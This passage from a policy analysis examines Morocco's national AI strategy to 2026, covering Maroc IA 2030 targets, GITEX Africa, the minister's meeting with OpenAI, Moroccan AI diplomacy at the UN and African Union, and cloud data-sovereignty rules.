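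These ideas came together in Maroc IA 2030, a national AI roadmap that CADE's *Morocco sets out national AI roadmap to 2030* describes as building on Digital Morocco 2030. It gave Morocco the separate AI plan that both UNESCO and the Council had found missing. Its main target, according to the government portal Maroc.ma, is 100 billion dirhams in GDP by 2030. In 2024, Middle East Online had reported the same sum as the contribution of the entire digital strategy. The two figures should not be added together, because either the targets overlap or the government now expects from AI alone what it once expected from the whole strategy.

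### Results by the end of 2026

The ministry presented its progress on Maroc IA 2030 in Rabat on 8 September 2026 and announced that the roadmap was entering its implementation phase. *Morocco is officially entering its AI era* (El Khyat, 2026) describes the goal as making AI part of the economy, education and public services. *Le Maroc pose les premières briques de son infrastructure nationale d'IA* (Mokhliss, 2026) reports that the programme was beginning to produce its "first deliverables". The presentation took place fifteen days before a general election, which gave the ministry a strong reason to show results.

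Mezzour's party came first in that election. On 16 October, according to the newspaper Emarat Al Youm, the king appointed a government under Fatima Ezzahra El Mansouri, one of the party's leaders. It included Morocco's first ministry with AI in its name, and Seghrouchni handed over to Ahmed Rahhou three days later. Rahhou is an engineer who once ran the bank CIH and later chaired the competition authority. Critics objected that he was 68 and not an AI specialist. Le360's *Ahmed Rahhou au ministère de l’IA* replied that a minister must be able to recruit experts and make decisions, but need not be an AI researcher. Mezzour's record partly supports that argument, since her technical training did not lead to a detailed AI policy.

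Rahhou's first statements suggest that much remained to be done. In parliament on 16 November, he said that the ministry was developing AI assistants for public administration, including one to help businesses, and would speed up the start of the Jazari Institutes, according to Alyaoum24. The network was therefore not yet fully running eighteen months after Seghrouchni's announcement. Rahhou also spoke of raising 2.5 billion dirhams to finance startups. This was about ten times the sum Mezzour had announced in Casablanca, although hers was for buying from startups and his may include private money. His ministry's plans relied on a sovereign AI platform and national language models in Arabic and Amazigh, the Berber language. This is close to what the Council had asked for in 2024, if the Arabic model handles Darija.

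Regulation was still at an early stage. In June 2026, two years after her first bill, Hanaa Belkheir (also spelled Benkhair) again argued for a national AI agency in an interview by Chaker (2026), *Proposition de loi pour créer une Agence nationale de l’IA*. In November, Rahhou said that Morocco had started work on a framework for AI and warned against bans. A week later, the news site Hespress reported that the planned rules would not impose obligations on global companies. The decision is understandable, since a country of Morocco's size has little power to dictate terms to such firms. But foreign companies make the most capable AI systems that Moroccans use, and these rules would leave those companies largely unaffected.

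## Mezzour on Africa's part in AI and work with foreign companies

Digital Morocco 2030 relied on foreign investors, and Mezzour's ministry had sought them from the start. According to PAM, she told parliament in May 2023 that the ministry had signed agreements with global companies since November 2021 to create more than 15,800 offshoring jobs. The investment came to 1.01 billion dirhams, or about 64,000 dirhams per job, so most of these projects were probably offices and call centres rather than expensive computing facilities. The ministry's main event for attracting more investment was GITEX Africa, a technology trade fair held in Marrakech every year since 2023.

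### GITEX Africa in 2023 and 2024

Kaoun International, the overseas events company of Dubai World Trade Centre, organises the fair. Morocco's Digital Development Agency hosted it under the authority of Mezzour's ministry.

The first edition ran from 31 May to 2 June 2023. The organiser's account, GITEX's *Crosscontinent support of international governments catalyses new golden age* (2023), gives 900 exhibitors and start-ups, 250 conference speakers and 30 ministerial delegations. Akhannouch opened the fair and named AI as one of several promising sectors. Mezzour also spoke, but the account does not quote her.

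The second edition, from 29 to 31 May 2024, was much larger, though by how much is uncertain. Tech Africa News' *GITEX AFRICA 2024 to Propel AI-Driven Digital Transformation in Morocco* (2024) reports 1,400 exhibiting companies and a 70% increase, but going from 900 to 1,400 is a 56% increase. Faouzi's *GITEX Africa 2024 Explores AI’s Transformative Impact on Continent’s National Economies* (2024) reports more than 1,500 exhibitors, which is closer to 70% growth. Morocco later told the African Union that 45,000 people had visited.

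AI was one of many conference topics at GITEX Africa in 2023. It became the main topic in 2024 because tools such as ChatGPT had introduced it to a wide public and the big suppliers had products to sell. Financial Afrik's *Marrakech AI Everything Expo de GITEX Africa* (2024) lists Microsoft, IBM, Huawei, Nvidia and Google among the companies due to appear at the fair's AI exhibition.

The publicity also said that AI would add $1.2 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030, or 5.6% of the continent's GDP. These figures are inconsistent, because $1.2 trillion would be 5.6% of GDP only if Africa's economy were worth more than $21 trillion, about seven times its actual size. According to MAP, Seghrouchni later gave similarly inconsistent figures at the United Nations, $1.5 trillion and 6%. Mezzour's published comments on the fair do not include either estimate.

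### African cooperation or a Moroccan hub

Mezzour described the fair somewhat differently to different audiences. *Morocco unites global tech community’s commitment to advancing African digital economy* (NewsTrendsKE, 2023) quotes her at a press conference a week before the first edition, where she called it an opportunity for "Moroccan and African start-ups owners and young programmers" to meet investors and business incubators. Earlier that month, she had presented it in parliament as a way to publicize Morocco's potential and attract foreign investment. She had told parliament that she expected African governments to attend, but the start-ups she expected to benefit were Moroccan.

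Before the fair's 2024 edition, she told reporters that the king had stressed the opportunities digital technology offers African countries. But she expected the fair itself to "further consolidate Morocco's position as a regional digital hub", attract investment and create jobs.

Her clearest commitment to other African countries came in a speech at the tenth edition of a conference on digital transformation in Africa. PAM reports that she said Morocco was determined to work with "brotherly and friendly" countries on the continent to make digital technology a real lever of development. She then discussed a national training plan for Moroccans. PAM does not mention AI or any joint project in its account of the speech.

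On this evidence, Mezzour's African policy was mainly about Morocco's place as a hub. Others could still benefit from it. Only 200 of the 700 or so start-ups at the 2024 fair were Moroccan, and a founder from Dakar could find an investor in Marrakech whatever Morocco's motives. But Mezzour's reported remarks on Africa contain no proposal for cooperation in which governments would share data, computing power or training places.

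### The meeting with OpenAI

On 8 May 2024, Mezzour met Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, at the company's headquarters in San Francisco. They discussed cooperation on research and innovation in Morocco. According to Barlaman Today's *Technological Advancement Mezzour Unlocks Areas of Cooperation with OpenAI COO* (2024), they also discussed "developing an AI system suited to the distinctive characteristics of Moroccan society". Mezzour described Morocco's AI programmes and its supply of young computing talent.

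The phrase about an AI system suggests a Moroccan chatbot, perhaps one that speaks Darija, but the Arabic version makes this less certain. Al-Ramshi (2024), in *غيثة مزور تبحث بسان فرانسيسكو سبل تعزيز التعاون مع شركة “OpenAI”*, an article on PAM's website, uses *manzuma*, which can also mean "ecosystem", so the two sides may only have discussed how to build up an AI industry suited to Morocco.

Neither account mentions an agreement, a sum of money or a next meeting, and none seems to have followed. The meeting was one stop on a promotional tour. Al-Ramshi says the purpose was to tell American executives about Morocco's prospects. Barlaman Today, in English, says the executives "hope to take advantage" of those prospects, which makes them sound keener than the Arabic does.

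Seghrouchni got further with a smaller company, the French developer Mistral AI. On 12 September 2025, she signed a memorandum of understanding with it covering AI skills, research and support for start-ups, iAfrica reported. Such memoranda often commit the parties to little, but Mezzour returned from San Francisco without one.

### Becoming a "major producer"

Nine days after meeting Lightcap, Mezzour spoke at the presentation of UNESCO's readiness report in Rabat about Morocco becoming a "major producer" in AI. According to The North Africa Post, Morocco would do this by supporting start-ups, increasing research and development, and attracting specialised international players.

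She did not explain what Morocco would produce. If she meant advanced models, the aim was unrealistic, given how little Morocco spent on AI research. Moroccan firms had a much better prospect of building applications and services on other companies' models and selling them abroad, which would have suited an offshoring industry that needed to move into more advanced work. But a firm that builds on OpenAI's models has to pay OpenAI and accept its terms, and can lose its product if the terms change. Morocco could export a lot of AI services this way and still depend on foreign companies for the models, which are the most important part.

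Attracting foreign firms can also work against the other two means. All three need the same engineers, and a multinational can usually pay more than a start-up or a university. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council wrote in an opinion on cloud computing, which L'ODJ reproduces, that Morocco was short of qualified staff and that intense international competition for them made the shortage worse.

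There is still a fairly strong case for inviting foreign companies in. Engineers who would otherwise emigrate may stay if a good employer opens an office in Casablanca, and some of them will later start their own companies with what they have learned. Morocco also had no quick way to build everything itself. The benefit to Morocco depends largely on the terms of each deal, such as whether the company does research in the country, trains people beyond its own staff or buys from local firms. Mezzour listed foreign companies and local capacity together, as if one would naturally support the other. The published accounts contain no conditions that she wanted such companies to meet.

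### Who led Morocco's AI diplomacy

Morocco was active in international discussions of AI in 2024, but the sources credit people other than the digital minister with leading that work.

Omar Hilale, Morocco's permanent representative to the United Nations in New York, was the Moroccan diplomat involved in the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* says the United States led the draft, with more than 120 other member states as co-sponsors. The North Africa Post's *US, Moroccan ambassadors to UN present to media first-ever UN resolution* calls Morocco the "main co-sponsor". This slightly overstates its position, since a joint statement of 14 March, EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), lists Morocco alphabetically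 among dozens of supporters. But Morocco did have a special role, since only Hilale and the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, spoke when the sponsors presented the text to the press.

Hilale used it to argue that AI should narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and that this would take investment in research and infrastructure. Jihane Rahhou (2024) reported in *Morocco, US Launch ‘Friends of AI for Sustainable Development’ Group at UN* that he and Thomas-Greenfield launched a "group of friends" at the UN on 21 June to continue the work. He was still co-chairing its meetings in 2026, before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, according to The North Africa Post's *Morocco’s Hilale Co-Chairs UN High-Level Meeting on AI*.

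AI Movement, the university centre that Seghrouchni then led, organised the high-level forum on AI in Africa in Rabat from 3 to 5 June 2024, with UNESCO as its partner. The university had created the centre in March 2021, according to MAP. UNESCO (2024) names the Moroccan ministers for education, energy and youth among those who attended. It does not name Mezzour, but its list is incomplete, so she may have attended. The education minister, Chakib Benmoussa, spoke at the opening, and Seghrouchni presented the final declaration.

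Participants approved this "African Consensus of Rabat" by acclamation. It calls for a common framework for governing AI, for using AI in the public sector and for the common good, and for ethical development based on human rights. According to UNESCO (2024), the discussions also produced more practical recommendations, including infrastructure, larger data sets in African languages and measures against brain drain. Brain drain is the weak point in any plan to become a major AI producer.

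UNESCO, the Moroccan government and AI Movement also signed an agreement after two years of preparation. It is unclear who signed for the government, so Mezzour may have had a part in this one.

African Union staff wrote the union's AI strategy under Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy. The African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024) reports that ministers endorsed it unanimously at an online session from 11 to 13 June. Lesotho's minister, Nthati Moorosi, who chaired the committee, asked that the world consider Africa's needs when it addresses the "artificial intelligence alignment problem", the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This request was closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than anything in Mezzour's reported speeches.

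A Moroccan delegation took part in the session. Machahid24 (2024) does not name its members, but they talked mostly about projects of Mezzour's ministry, including GITEX Africa, the training programme JobInTech and the coming digital strategy. The ministry probably wrote the speech, and Mezzour may have delivered it. The delegation said Morocco was among the first countries to adopt UNESCO's Recommendation, a rather empty boast because all the member states had adopted it together.

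The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. Mezzour is not among the dozens of contributors named in its acknowledgements. In the strategy, the African Union asks member states to write national AI strategies, make AI a national priority, keep their AI talent in Africa and draw up flexible rules for the safety of advanced systems. Digital Morocco 2030 followed two months later without any such safety rules. The African Union's request came late in the preparation of Digital Morocco 2030, but Mezzour does not mention the request in her reported remarks from her final months in office.

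Ambassadors work for the foreign ministry, so a digital minister's absence from much of this is unsurprising. The foreign ministry also raised AI at the African Union's Peace and Security Council, which held its first ministerial meeting on AI under Moroccan presidency on 20 March 2025, according to Aldar's *FM Calls for AI that Serves Peace, Security, Sustainable Development in Africa*. Mezzour had left office by then.

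### Cloud services and digital sovereignty

Mezzour said little in public about who should control Morocco's data. In parliament she listed cloud computing among the national strategy's catalysts, and at the African conference she called infrastructure and digital platforms a precondition for the digital transition. Both remarks were about capacity, while the strategy itself went further, with its split between a sovereign cloud and foreign data centres.

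The Moroccan delegation told the African Union that GITEX Africa had already led to a memorandum of understanding with Oracle, an American software company, for a very large ("hyperscale") cloud centre to serve Morocco and the region. Such a centre would give local start-ups computing power close to home. But a company subject to American law would control it, so it matters which data go there.

Decree 2-24-921 of 22 October 2024 regulates how organisations of vital importance, those whose failure would seriously harm the country, may use cloud providers. It aims to keep critical data under Moroccan jurisdiction, according to APAnews. The decree builds on cyber security law 05-20 of 2020, which made the state's cyber security directorate responsible for protecting critical information systems. An order of 1 August 2025 then set detailed requirements for providers on encryption, data location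 and incident handling, with an audit at least once a year, according to the hosting company Nindohost.

The decree was more likely the work of the cyber security directorate, which was outside Mezzour's ministry, than her own. It dates from the day before she left office, but neither source credits her with it. Its effect also depends on organisations first classifying their data by sensitivity, so that they can tell which data need protection. The 2020 law requires this classification, but the Economic, Social and Environmental Council had found that it was behind schedule.

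Seghrouchni presented the decree as part of her more explicit push for sovereignty. She argued that the country's move to digital services would fail without "national control over technology and data management", APAnews reported. She also promoted a 500-megawatt AI data centre campus in Dakhla, a city in the disputed territory of Western Sahara, which Morocco largely controls. Control over technology is a bigger demand than control over data, and Morocco was a long way from meeting it. Seghrouchni was speaking at the launch of a generative AI product from the Moroccan arm of Orange, a French telecoms group, and her plan for developing local skills relied on Mistral, another French company.
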